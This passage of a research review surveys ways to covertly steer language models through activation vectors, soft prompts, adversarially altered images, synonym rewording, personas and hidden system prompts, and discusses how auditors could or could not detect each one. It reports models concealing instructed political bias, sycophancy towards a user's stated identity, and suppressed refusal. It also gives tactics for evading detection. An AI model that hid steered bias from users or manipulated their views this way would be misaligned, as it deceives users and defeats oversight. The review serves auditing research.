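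Shortening is also difficult with another kind of intervention. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) multiplied a few of the numbers inside an early layer while models summarised sentences. This could lengthen the summaries, but it shortened them only when the prompt already specified the length of the source and the number of tokens to keep.

An ordinary instruction can shorten answers much further. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) told three small models to give complete answers within about 200 words, and the models used 45% fewer tokens. The reduction ranged from 17.5% on Mistral 7B to 68.4% on Qwen 2.5 3B, while the average quality score fell only from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10. These were general questions, whose answers probably contain more padding than worked mathematics, so the gap between prompting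 and vectors may be smaller than it looks. Still, a covert operator who wants much shorter answers would do better with a prompt. A vector is enough to make answers a quarter longer, and few users would be likely to notice.

### Political stance moves across languages, at very different costs

The attention component in each layer consists of separate units called heads. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, looked for the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish liberal from conservative text. They trained a probe on each head, using 1,280 examples of each ideology, and the best one classified 90% of texts correctly. They then steered the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total:

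new head output = old head output + *α* × *σ* × *v*

*v* points from the average conservative activation to the average liberal one, or the reverse, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along *v*. So at the main strength of 25, each head's output moves by 25 standard deviations, well outside its usual range.

Gurgurov and colleagues measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and places the answers on an economic and a social axis. They worded the questions in 11 ways, and in English the model moved towards the intended ideology with all 11. Vectors built from English text also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. They plot these shifts without giving an average size, so we can't compare them numerically with the results for sentiment.

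This table shows their figures for the damage at a strength of 25, measured as the average number of the 62 answers that were irrelevant or refusals.

| Language | No steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

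The same intervention could pass unnoticed in English and ruin more than half the answers in Turkish. It could also leave answers intact when steering in one political direction but ruin them in the other, and the harmful direction was different for Romanian and Turkish. An auditor who tests only in English would miss these failures. Raising the strength to 30 made Romanian answers fail in both directions and began to damage Slovenian ones.

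A consistent shift across 62 propositions and 11 wordings is better evidence of a change in values than one slanted answer about rent caps. But the model only had to choose an option. As with the refusal vector that Gao and colleagues tested, the effect may not carry over to free text, so the steered model might still give even-handed explanations.

A model's existing political leaning affects how suspicious a shift looks. Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven models without steering and found that larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left, with English answers often among the most extreme. A mild push in that direction would probably attract less attention than one towards the right.

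### Honesty is at least three separate targets

A model can be dishonest by asserting something it internally represents as false, by making up an answer when it lacks one, or by dropping a correct answer to please the user. A steering vector that affects one of these behaviours may not affect the others.

Much of the groundwork for steering models toward false statements was meant to make them truthful. Gurgurov and colleagues took their method from Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 to elicit truthful answers. The length experiments show that a vector can work well in one direction and badly in the other, so reversing a truthfulness vector may not be an easy way to make a model lie. A fixed vector might push a model away from naming the correct capital of Australia, but it would probably not determine which wrong city the model names or keep the story consistent over a long conversation.

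Experiments on steering hallucination, in which a model makes things up, have given conflicting results. Bas and Novak found that a steering vector made Llama 3.1 8B hallucinate far more than a one-line prompt did. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce hallucination with five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and had much less success. They distinguished extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims without support in the prompt or the training data, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the text the model was given.

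Steering hardly changed extrinsic hallucination in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by 50% compared with its unsteered score. Steering affected intrinsic hallucination more often, again with large differences between models. The most likely reason for the conflict with Bas and Novak is the direction of the steering. A model can invent an answer to any question, but a steering vector can't supply the knowledge needed for a correct one. If so, hallucination is easy to increase but hard to reduce, which favours someone who wants to do harm.

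Steering against sycophancy, the third target, can also make a model less likely to correct its mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes conversations in which a user challenges a model's answer. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations when it kept a correct answer and when it gave one up. On Qwen3 4B, steering at a strength of 8 reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, and the share of wrong answers that it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy stayed the same.

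The vector made the model stubborn in general. A user might mistake this for integrity, and an audit that compared only accuracy before and after steering would not detect it. Applying the vector only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right hardly helped, because the classifier wasn't good enough. On the larger Qwen3 8B, steering reduced caving only from 4.8% to 3.2% at best. These tests used short, pre-written replies, so the effect may differ when the model can reconsider in its own words.

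### Refusal depends largely, but not entirely, on one direction

Refusal is the best-known example of a behaviour tied to a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that intervening on one direction could largely suppress refusals in open chat models, or make the models refuse harmless requests.

Siu and colleagues point to two later alternatives to this picture. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) describe refusal as an affine function, so a position along the direction has to be measured from a reference point other than zero. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a space with several dimensions, so more than one direction can affect refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, steering could stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

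How easily a behaviour can be steered also depends on the model and the method. In the *SteeringSafety* experiments, some methods changed refusal strongly and others barely changed it. On Gemma 2 2B, one method produced no usable direction because every candidate changed the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions by more than a preset limit.

Safety training teaches models both to refuse some requests and to avoid toxic language, but refusal was easier to steer. Toxicity changed little until the summaries were badly degraded, so safety training doesn't make every behaviour equally hard to shift. This may be because refusing is mostly a single decision near the start of an answer, while toxic writing requires the model to go against its training in sentence after sentence.

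### Spillover into behaviours nobody meant to steer

The stubborn Qwen model is an example of spillover, which *SteeringSafety* measures systematically. Siu and colleagues steered each model towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination or away from demographic bias. They then tested it on 17 datasets covering those three areas and four others: social behaviour towards users, reasoning, factual integrity, and moral and political judgement. Of the five steering methods, three found a direction using mean differences and two used the main line of variation in the activations. The methods also differed in how they applied the direction.

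Their measure of spillover, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the untargeted datasets).

Squaring the changes prevents rises and falls from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Dividing the gain on the target by the entanglement shows how much an intervention achieves relative to its side effects. The table gives the best ratio any of the five methods reached.

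| Target | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering harmful requests | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| Less demographic bias | 7.05 | 5.46 | 8.70 |
| Less hallucination | 0.04 | 1.71 | 1.16 |

Relative to its side effects, steering changed refusal much more than hallucination, which supports ranking refusal as easier to steer. The high ratios of effect to side effects for bias are less impressive, because the models started with little measurable bias and even successful steering had an effect below 20%.

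Whichever behaviour Siu and colleagues targeted, steering spilled over most into social behaviour and moral and political judgement. The social tests covered sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation. The worst score on these tests degraded by 76%, but average entanglement, even in the most affected area, was just over 10% for Llama and around 5% for the other two models. Steering a model to answer harmful requests also tended to make it more sycophantic and more inclined to keep users talking. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average.

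Steering against intrinsic hallucination had a strange side effect, shifting Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the main steering experiments, Llama failed to give a valid choice in two-thirds of its answers to the political test, and Gemma in about a third, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead of the text the models wrote. It is therefore uncertain how large a shift users would see in the written answers.

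The summarisation experiments showed far fewer side effects. Steering for toxicity made summaries more negative, but otherwise the vectors generally did not change the other measured properties. Part of the difference is probably that Braun and colleagues measured only sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability, which would not have revealed a political or sycophantic side effect.

Steering one behaviour can change others, which can expose the intervention even if an auditor doesn't guess its target. In one setting, Siu and colleagues steered Llama against intrinsic hallucination only when a prompt seemed relevant. The model still became more willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral questions. A routine safety test could detect all of these changes. The auditor would then know the model had changed but could easily look for the wrong cause, since nothing in those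 results suggests hallucination.

Small side effects are harder to find. Each of the social tests has about 110 prompts, and a score near 50% on that many prompts has a standard error of almost 5 points. The average spillover in the worst-affected area for Gemma and Qwen is about the same size, so an auditor could easily miss it in a single run. Running the same prompts on the steered and unsteered models would help, but an outside auditor may not have the unsteered one.

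An operator can also reduce the traces. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on relevant prompts also reduced entanglement, except with demographic bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled ordinary ones and triggered the vector too often. Selective steering would help little if the operator wanted a warmer tone or longer answers everywhere, because every prompt would be relevant.

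The same side effects can reach users without anyone intending to hide them. Suppose a developer openly steers a model to hallucinate less, then checks its factual accuracy and reasoning. Both look fine, so the developer releases the model, and neither the developer nor the users know that its political leaning has shifted. Testing another model first wouldn't have given a reliable warning, since Gemma and Llama shifted in opposite directions.

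## Soft prompts and altered images

Activation steering requires control of a model while it runs. A soft prompt instead goes in the model's input, and an operator can add it once, before the conversation starts.

### How a soft prompt is learned

A language model converts each token of text into a vector by looking it up in a table. The table in Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a written prompt of 10 tokens can only use vectors from that table. A soft prompt of the same length can use any 10 vectors, so whoever trains it has 40,960 numbers to adjust.

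Training needs examples, each with a question *x* and an answer *y* in the desired manner. The model's weights stay fixed. The trainer starts with random vectors *S*, puts them in front of the question and measures how improbable the model finds the desired answer, token by token:

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *S*, *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *S*, *x*, *y*₁) + …]

A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7. The trainer then calculates the gradient, which shows for each number in *S* whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it:

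new *S* = old *S* − *η* × gradient

Here *η* is a small step size. Repeating this many times is gradient descent, the method that also trains the model itself.

A trainer can't adjust words in such small steps, for example by making "cheerful" 1% more like "chatty", because nothing lies between one entry in the embedding table and the next. Training can move soft vectors anywhere, including far from every entry, so a finished soft prompt usually can't be translated back into words.

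Outsiders can't insert a soft prompt directly because the software converts anything they write into entries from the model's embedding table. A company that runs its own model can skip that conversion.

### Soft prompts for style and personality

In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) tried to protect system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before each conversation. They trained soft prompts on Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the answers the model gave under written instructions such as "Reply with a pirate accent". The table shows how close in meaning the answers were to those given under the written instruction, where 1 is identical.

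| Task | No style instruction | Soft prompt | Written instruction, second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Summarising news | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The last column compares two sets of answers generated with the same written instruction, so they differ only through random sampling. The soft prompt reproduced the style about as well as the original instruction did. Its small lead is probably not meaningful, since Pape and colleagues report the best scores reached during training. The method also worked for the leaked system prompt of an "anime girlfriend" chatbot, which is closer to a full persona.

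A prompt trained from ordinary tokens, rather than as a soft prompt, was mostly gibberish but contained giveaway words such as "pirate". An auditor who obtained the soft prompt would find only numbers, and would know that something unexplained was steering the model but not what effect it had.

For personality, there is a more direct comparison with other methods. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) trained a small network to turn five personality scores into a soft prompt of 64 vectors. Two copies of a model with different personalities then talked for 10 turns, and judges picked the one that showed more of a given trait, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

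| Method | Correct picks, AI judges (%) | Naturalness, AI judges (0 to 100) | Correct picks, people (%) | Naturalness, people (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written prompt | 63.7 | 39.4 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 77.3 | 2.6 | 78.5 | 20.2 |
| Soft prompt plus fine-tuning | 75.3 | 43.0 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

The soft-prompt method made the traits as recognisable as steering vectors did, and the conversations sounded far more natural. However, Cho and colleagues had added a round of fine-tuning because the soft prompt made the dialogue less natural. The table is good evidence that a soft prompt can convey personality, but not that it can do so unnoticed without the fine-tuning.

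A soft prompt can be as small as a single vector. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains one vector for each behaviour, places it after the user's text and combines vectors to steer several behaviours at once.

### How an image can play the same part

A model that reads images has an encoder that turns each picture into a sequence of vectors and places them beside the vectors for the text. The image vectors are computed from the pixels' colours rather than looked up in a fixed table, so a slight change in colour moves them slightly. Someone with a copy of the model can therefore run gradient descent on the pixels, looking for a picture that seems almost unchanged to a person but whose vectors act like a soft prompt. The victim only has to come across the picture and ask a model about it.

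An altered image gives less freedom than a true soft prompt. It must stay close to the original, and its vectors must still represent what it shows, or the model's answers will make no sense.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open models from 2023: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They used 15 photographs with 100 questions each, training on 40% of the questions and testing on the rest. For each of 12 objectives, they compared altered images with two baselines, the unaltered image alone and the unaltered image with a written instruction, such as a request to answer "with a positive spin".

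Averaging the results over the three models gives a rough ranking. For Spanish, the gains over the unaltered image were 0.80, 0.21 and 0.37, which average 0.46.

| Objective | Share of answers that met it with no intervention | Gain from altered image | Gain from written instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Spanish | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Advertising sentence | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
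| Republican slant | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Democratic slant | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Inserted web link | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Informality | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Neutral sentiment | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Formality | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| English | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some gains were low because the scores were already near their maximum. Since 97% of answers were formal before steering, formality could rise by at most 0.03. Neutral sentiment could rise by at most 0.29 and rose by 0.08, which is 29% of the available room. Positive sentiment gained 33% of its available room and each political slant gained 30%, so these were all about as easy to steer as neutral sentiment. Negative sentiment gained only 4%.

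The order of the behaviours also differed between models. Politics moved further than positive sentiment on MiniGPT-4 but less far on LLaVA, where informality gained the most.

InstructBLIP can clearly answer negatively, even though images meant to make its answers negative lowered the negative share from 0.26 to 0.18. When Zhang and colleagues showed it images trained on MiniGPT-4, the share rose to 0.42. That figure is inflated because they picked the best of 10 saved versions of each image for the test.

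The best evidence that a soft prompt can do what a written instruction can't comes from LLaVA, which answered in Spanish 1% of the time when instructed to and 21% of the time when given an altered image. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training LLaVA to describe pictures suppressed abilities that its underlying language model still had, and that the altered images recovered them. But they tried only one instruction for each objective, and a better one might have worked. The instructions were a particularly poor baseline for InstructBLIP, whose answers became much less formal when it was instructed to be formal.

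### Relevance, visibility and transfer

The altered images rarely made the answers go off topic. An AI judge found 95% to 98% of the answers relevant on average, compared with 98% to 100% for unaltered images, although this test is lenient, as the earlier Spanish example shows. The alterations changed the encoders' output much more than one would expect from the answers. In MiniGPT-4, the similarity between the vectors for an altered photograph and the original averaged 0.58. It was about 0.69 for ordinary edits such as blurring or flipping, and 0.54 for an unrelated photograph.

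Making the alteration harder to see weakened its effect. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and the main experiments allowed changes of up to 32. With a limit of 16, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The share was 0.18 with no alteration, so halving the limit removed about two-thirds of the gain. Compressing the image as a JPEG brought the share down to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues could make the effect survive compression, but only with a visible patch on the image.

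Images trained on MiniGPT-4 also steered the other open models, but they hardly worked on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024. Images meant to make its answers positive lowered the positive share from 0.28 to 0.23, and images meant to make them negative raised the negative share only from 0.05 to 0.06. Images meant to make them neutral had a larger effect, raising the neutral share from 0.67 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may preprocess images or use a different kind of encoder.

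### Newer tests on open models

The three 2023 models followed instructions poorly by later standards, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Later studies got larger shifts. In *Phi*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained images to make a target answer more likely and the model's usual answer less likely. GPT-4o then rated how well the free-text answers expressed the target on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 11B, a 2024 model.

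| Target | Unaltered image | Written instruction | Altered image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticising a city | 1.00 | 1.48 | 3.77 |
| Criticising a pizza | 1.56 | 3.82 | 4.32 |
| Criticising a person | 1.23 | 1.86 | 3.13 |
| Seeking wealth | 1.74 | 2.94 | 3.89 |
| Seeking power | 2.14 | 3.86 | 4.32 |
| Making things up | 1.15 | 4.02 | 4.14 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that images can make answers negative, even though Lan and colleagues limited pixel changes to 16. Pushing the model away from its usual answer may explain the improvement. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scoring also differs, and it rewards detail as well as the target opinion.

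The preferences in the rows on wealth and power are closer to values. In a related test, LLaVA-1.5 chose a picture of war over a picture of peace 67% of the time with an altered image, up from 27%. But each image targeted one preference, and the test questions covered only that subject, so these results are only weak evidence of a change in values.

*VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) used a single image to steer a model's answers to many multiple-choice questions. The images could raise or lower refusal, but they lowered sycophancy and barely raised it. Each score is the probability, out of 100, of the answer that shows the behaviour. Refusal rose from 64 to 83 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 52 to 94 on Idefics2, a 2024 model. Sycophancy fell from 69 and 75.5 to about 39 on the two models, while images meant to raise it added less than one point on either.

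Phute and Balakrishnan say sycophancy did not rise because it was already high. This isn't very convincing, because refusal started almost as high on LLaVA-1.5 and still rose by 19 points. The multiple-choice format is another possible cause, since Gao and colleagues found that a sycophancy vector worked in free text but not in multiple choice. A general knowledge test would not reveal the steering to an auditor, because accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points across about 14,000 questions.

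Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026), in *SteeringFrames*, did increase sycophancy in free text, on three newer models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. They altered only a decorative frame around the photograph, training the frame to reproduce the effect of a steering vector. The same frame also worked with new photographs and new questions. On average, it produced 67% of the vector's increase in unwarranted praise. On Qwen2.5-VL, frames for a Shakespearean style and for Gen Z slang produced 87% and 132% of the vector's effect. Short sound clips trained in the same way for a model that accepts audio produced only 26% and 51%.

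A user would spot a Shakespearean answer at once but might accept a little extra praise. The frame is harder to spot than either. Bissenali and colleagues showed 15 volunteers pairs of images and asked which looked more suspicious. The volunteers picked a trained frame over the same frame before training 60% of the time. With a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 77%, the study is too small to show whether people can tell the two apart. The volunteers were also comparing two images and looking for something suspicious, so the frame would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

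### Commercial models and the remaining gaps

Training one of these frames requires the target model's weights, so outsiders can't do it with closed commercial models, but they can still affect those models by altering the images they process. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 12 objectives) altered eight genuine photographs of historical events and asked leading models from early 2026 whether the photographs were real. Claude Opus 4.6 classified them as fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5%, Grok 4.2 97.5% and a Gemini 3 model 100%.

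These answers are false because the altered images change what the models perceive, not because the models are less candid. The team points out that such images transfer well between models, probably because different models recognise things in similar ways. Images that carry hidden instructions transfer unreliably, which is consistent with the failure on GPT-4o. Someone who wants a commercial model to criticise a product is therefore more likely to succeed by changing how the product looks to the model than by trying to make the model more critical.

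How well an input can replace a steering vector also depends on the behaviour. Akar found in 2026 that matching a vector through the input worked almost fully for making a model answer in German, but only partly for refusal.

Direct experiments with soft prompts mostly concern persona and ways of speaking. The evidence for sentiment, political stance and honesty comes from altered images, as does most of the evidence for refusal. Published tests of verbosity are hard to find for either method and may not exist. Pape and colleagues fixed every answer at 125 tokens, so they couldn't have seen a change in length. It is a guess, but a soft prompt trained on short answers would probably produce short answers, because the training rewards stopping where the examples stop.

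## Reworded prompts, assigned personas and hidden instructions

Ordinary text can steer commercial models, and it requires neither the copy of the model nor the many rounds of training needed to produce soft prompts and altered images. A model processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens, so any part of it can change the answer, including parts the user didn't write or can't see.

A developer can steer a model covertly by rewording a question while keeping its meaning roughly the same, by assigning the model a persona, such as a retired accountant or a socialist historian, or by putting instructions in the system prompt, which chat apps don't normally show. Users have no reason to suspect a reworded question, even though they can read it. They usually can't see a persona or an instruction in the system prompt, so they could detect it only from the answers.

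### Synonyms that change a recommendation

People often use prompts that apps suggest or websites publish. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a supplier of prompts could bias the answers by replacing a few words with synonyms. In a request for a games console, for example, "ultimate" became "superior" and "diverse" became "dissimilar". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then mentioned Xbox about 56 percentage points more often in its longer answers.

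The experiments covered 77 product categories and 11 societal topics, such as the most influential US president, on six small open models. The largest increase in mentions of a target was 78.3 points, but average gains were small. Among targets that a model already mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of its answers, brands gained an average of 0.43 to 2.05 points, depending on the model, and targets on societal topics, such as nations and political parties, gained 0.26 to 1.68. A supplier who can try thousands of prompts and publish the best ones benefits from the rare large effects, but someone with one question and one target should expect almost no gain.

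Freer rewording had larger effects. Across several phrasings of the same shopping request, the gap between the best and worst phrasing for a brand averaged 3.6 to 18.6 points, depending on the model. Switching between two questions about pressure cookers took a Gemma model from never mentioning Instant Pot to always mentioning it. However, one question focused on durability and convenience and the other on presets and digital displays, so part of the change may be a sensible response to a different request.

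Lin and colleagues then asked 845 people to imagine they were shopping. Each person saw either an original prompt or an altered one, along with an answer to it, and rated both for qualities such as clarity. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the ratings for the original and altered versions were statistically equivalent. One exception was the altered prompt for games consoles, which participants found less clear. With the altered prompts, the share of people who would pick the target brand rose from 25% to 57% for televisions and from 11% to 41% for parcel delivery, but only from 5% to 7% for laptops.

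Nobody saw the two versions side by side, so the study shows that altered prompts aroused hardly any more suspicion than the originals. It doesn't show whether people could tell them apart. Suspicion is the more relevant measure for covert steering, since a real user would see only one version. The brand figures are close to a best case, though, because the researchers chose prompts with large effects. More recent experiments on wording use stronger models but don't test whether users notice anything.

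### Loaded terms and stated identities

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on policy questions covering ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each question was asked in the vocabulary of each political side, using terms such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, each leaning towards the side whose vocabulary was used. Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

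Adding a slanted premise had a larger effect (1.14 points). For example, one version of a question about immigration might first mention pressure on public services, and the other the contribution to economic growth. This result is harder to interpret because the multiple-choice version asked the model to agree or disagree with two separate statements, one from each side, so a model that agreed with everything would appear highly steerable. But premises also had a strong effect in free text, where that explanation doesn't apply.

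Nobody has to intend this kind of steering. A user can cause it by writing "illegal immigrants" out of habit.

Telling a model who is asking moves its answers much further. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 survey questions on which supporters of the two main US parties differ most. In some runs, they added a single sentence before the question to identify the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

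| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' (range over six models) |
| --- | --- |
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share stayed within 5 points of its level with no stated identity, so not every introduction changed the models' answers.

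Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far to the right as to the left, measured by the distance between their answers and those of each party's supporters. Much of this asymmetry arises because the models already leaned left. The share closer to Democrats could rise by only 23 to 30 points, and it rose by 10 to 17, or between a third and three-quarters of the possible rise. The conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 points out of a possible 70 to 77, or between about a third and nine-tenths, so the two proportional ranges overlap. The models that leaned furthest left without an identity also tended to move furthest right with the conservative one, which is hard to reconcile with a firm commitment to left-wing positions.

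A service could store a user's politics in a profile and add them to every prompt, even if the user's message doesn't mention them. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues supplied short user biographies, stated ideology shifted the answers far more than race, gender, age or education did. An app that passes on only demographic details would therefore have a smaller effect than one that includes its users' ideology.

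### Larger models follow political personas further

A prompt can give the model a persona to adopt, which is different from stating who the user is. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave political personas to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models then took the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each persona. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on economics with no persona, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist.

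The table shows how often the Gemma models' preferred answers matched the assigned persona. A model that ignored the propositions would score 50%.

| Persona | Questions | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian left | Economic | 50% | 57% | 78% | 84% |
| Libertarian left | Social | 50% | 63% | 89% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | Economic | 50% | 53% | 81% | 85% |
| Libertarian right | Social | 50% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
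| Authoritarian left | Economic | 50% | 58% | 84% | 89% |
| Authoritarian left | Social | 50% | 48% | 47% | 53% |
| Authoritarian right | Economic | 50% | 50% | 74% | 77% |
| Authoritarian right | Social | 50% | 53% | 76% | 81% |

Larger models followed nearly every persona better, and the Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The exception is the authoritarian left persona, whose economic half worked very well but whose social half hardly worked on any model. Refusals don't explain this, since a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the written explanations that the team checked for this persona's social questions. In one, Gemma 3 27B appealed to socialist equality to reject a statement about racial superiority, and the test counts that rejection as libertarian. The models may combine "authoritarian" and "left" differently from the test, but Debevc and colleagues leave the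 cause open.

Longer personas, with several sentences about economic and social principles, pushed the larger models further towards the extremes than a short label did. The extra length made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. It has little downside for a covert operator, because a persona in the system prompt stays hidden however long it is.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, used far more personas but only two political labels. They took 200,000 short synthetic descriptions of people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each. The table shows the average shift on the same test for two pairs of related models. Positive numbers mean the model's answers moved to the right on economics or became more authoritarian on social questions.

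| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.52 | 3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.67 | 7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.55 | 6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Both studies found that larger models generally respond more strongly to political personas, but they found different asymmetries. In the table above, the models moved furthest away from the libertarian left, where most of their answers already were. Bernardelle and colleagues didn't test an authoritarian-left label, so their results can't confirm the failure on that persona.

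Three of the four small models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, moved to the economic right when given the left-libertarian label. This is possibly because they responded more to "libertarian", which in American usage usually means a supporter of free markets, than to "left". An operator can't assume that a label will push every model in the direction it names.

Personas can also shift a model's political answers when they have no political label. Descriptions related to business tended to produce more right-wing economic answers than the average persona, and those related to history tended to produce more left-wing ones. Some descriptions contained political hints, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so the profession alone may not explain the shift. Still, a developer who makes a model act as a business consultant to improve its tone could change its political answers without knowing it.

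### Instructions the user cannot see

System prompts can shift free text as well as questionnaire answers. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by making school leavers do three months of national service. The system prompt told the model to be a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. The model wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

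In English, the average gap between the two instructions was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B's default answers did not indicate how easily an instruction could reverse them. It was among the models least likely to endorse restrictions by default, but it endorsed nearly all of them when told to defend government authority.

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, resisted hidden instructions most. It averaged only 2.4 even when told to defend government authority. But its scores shifted less in English than in Romanian or Chinese, whereas the models as a group shifted most in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its English safety training may not carry over fully to other languages. Testing it only in English would therefore overstate its resistance.

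A shift of 3 points out of 4 is too large to be covert, since a user who asked about several restrictions would soon notice that the model's answers favoured all of them. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit for hidden instructions, built subtler biased system prompts. It added a sympathetic background to a neutral prompt and told the model to let its values guide its answers "without explicit mention".

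Such concealment can work even on an old model. When told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned this identity in 18% to 89% of its explanations, according to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). When it was also told to hide the identity, the effect on its answers was similar or larger. Without the instruction to hide it, however, only the "Radical Republican" identity had a statistically significant effect.

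### Length and other matters of style

Instructions about style seem easier to follow than instructions about politics, but they often cause spillover. In their rewriting experiments, Chang and colleagues scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length in words, with each score scaled to run from 0 to 1. A request then becomes an arrow from the original text's scores to the desired ones, and the model's rewrite produces a second arrow. Comparing the arrows gives a number for each of the two kinds of error described earlier:

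miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

side effects = error at right angles to the requested direction / size of the actual change

Suppose a user wants a text to be longer by 0.3 and otherwise unchanged. The model makes it longer by 0.2 and also more formal by 0.2. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The actual change has a size of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71. The median for the best Llama 3 model was 0.72, so in a typical rewrite the unrequested change was about as large as the requested one. Some of the unrequested change was in properties the model had been asked to change, because the main experiments asked for changes to three of the four properties at once, and changing them in the wrong proportions also counts as a side effect.

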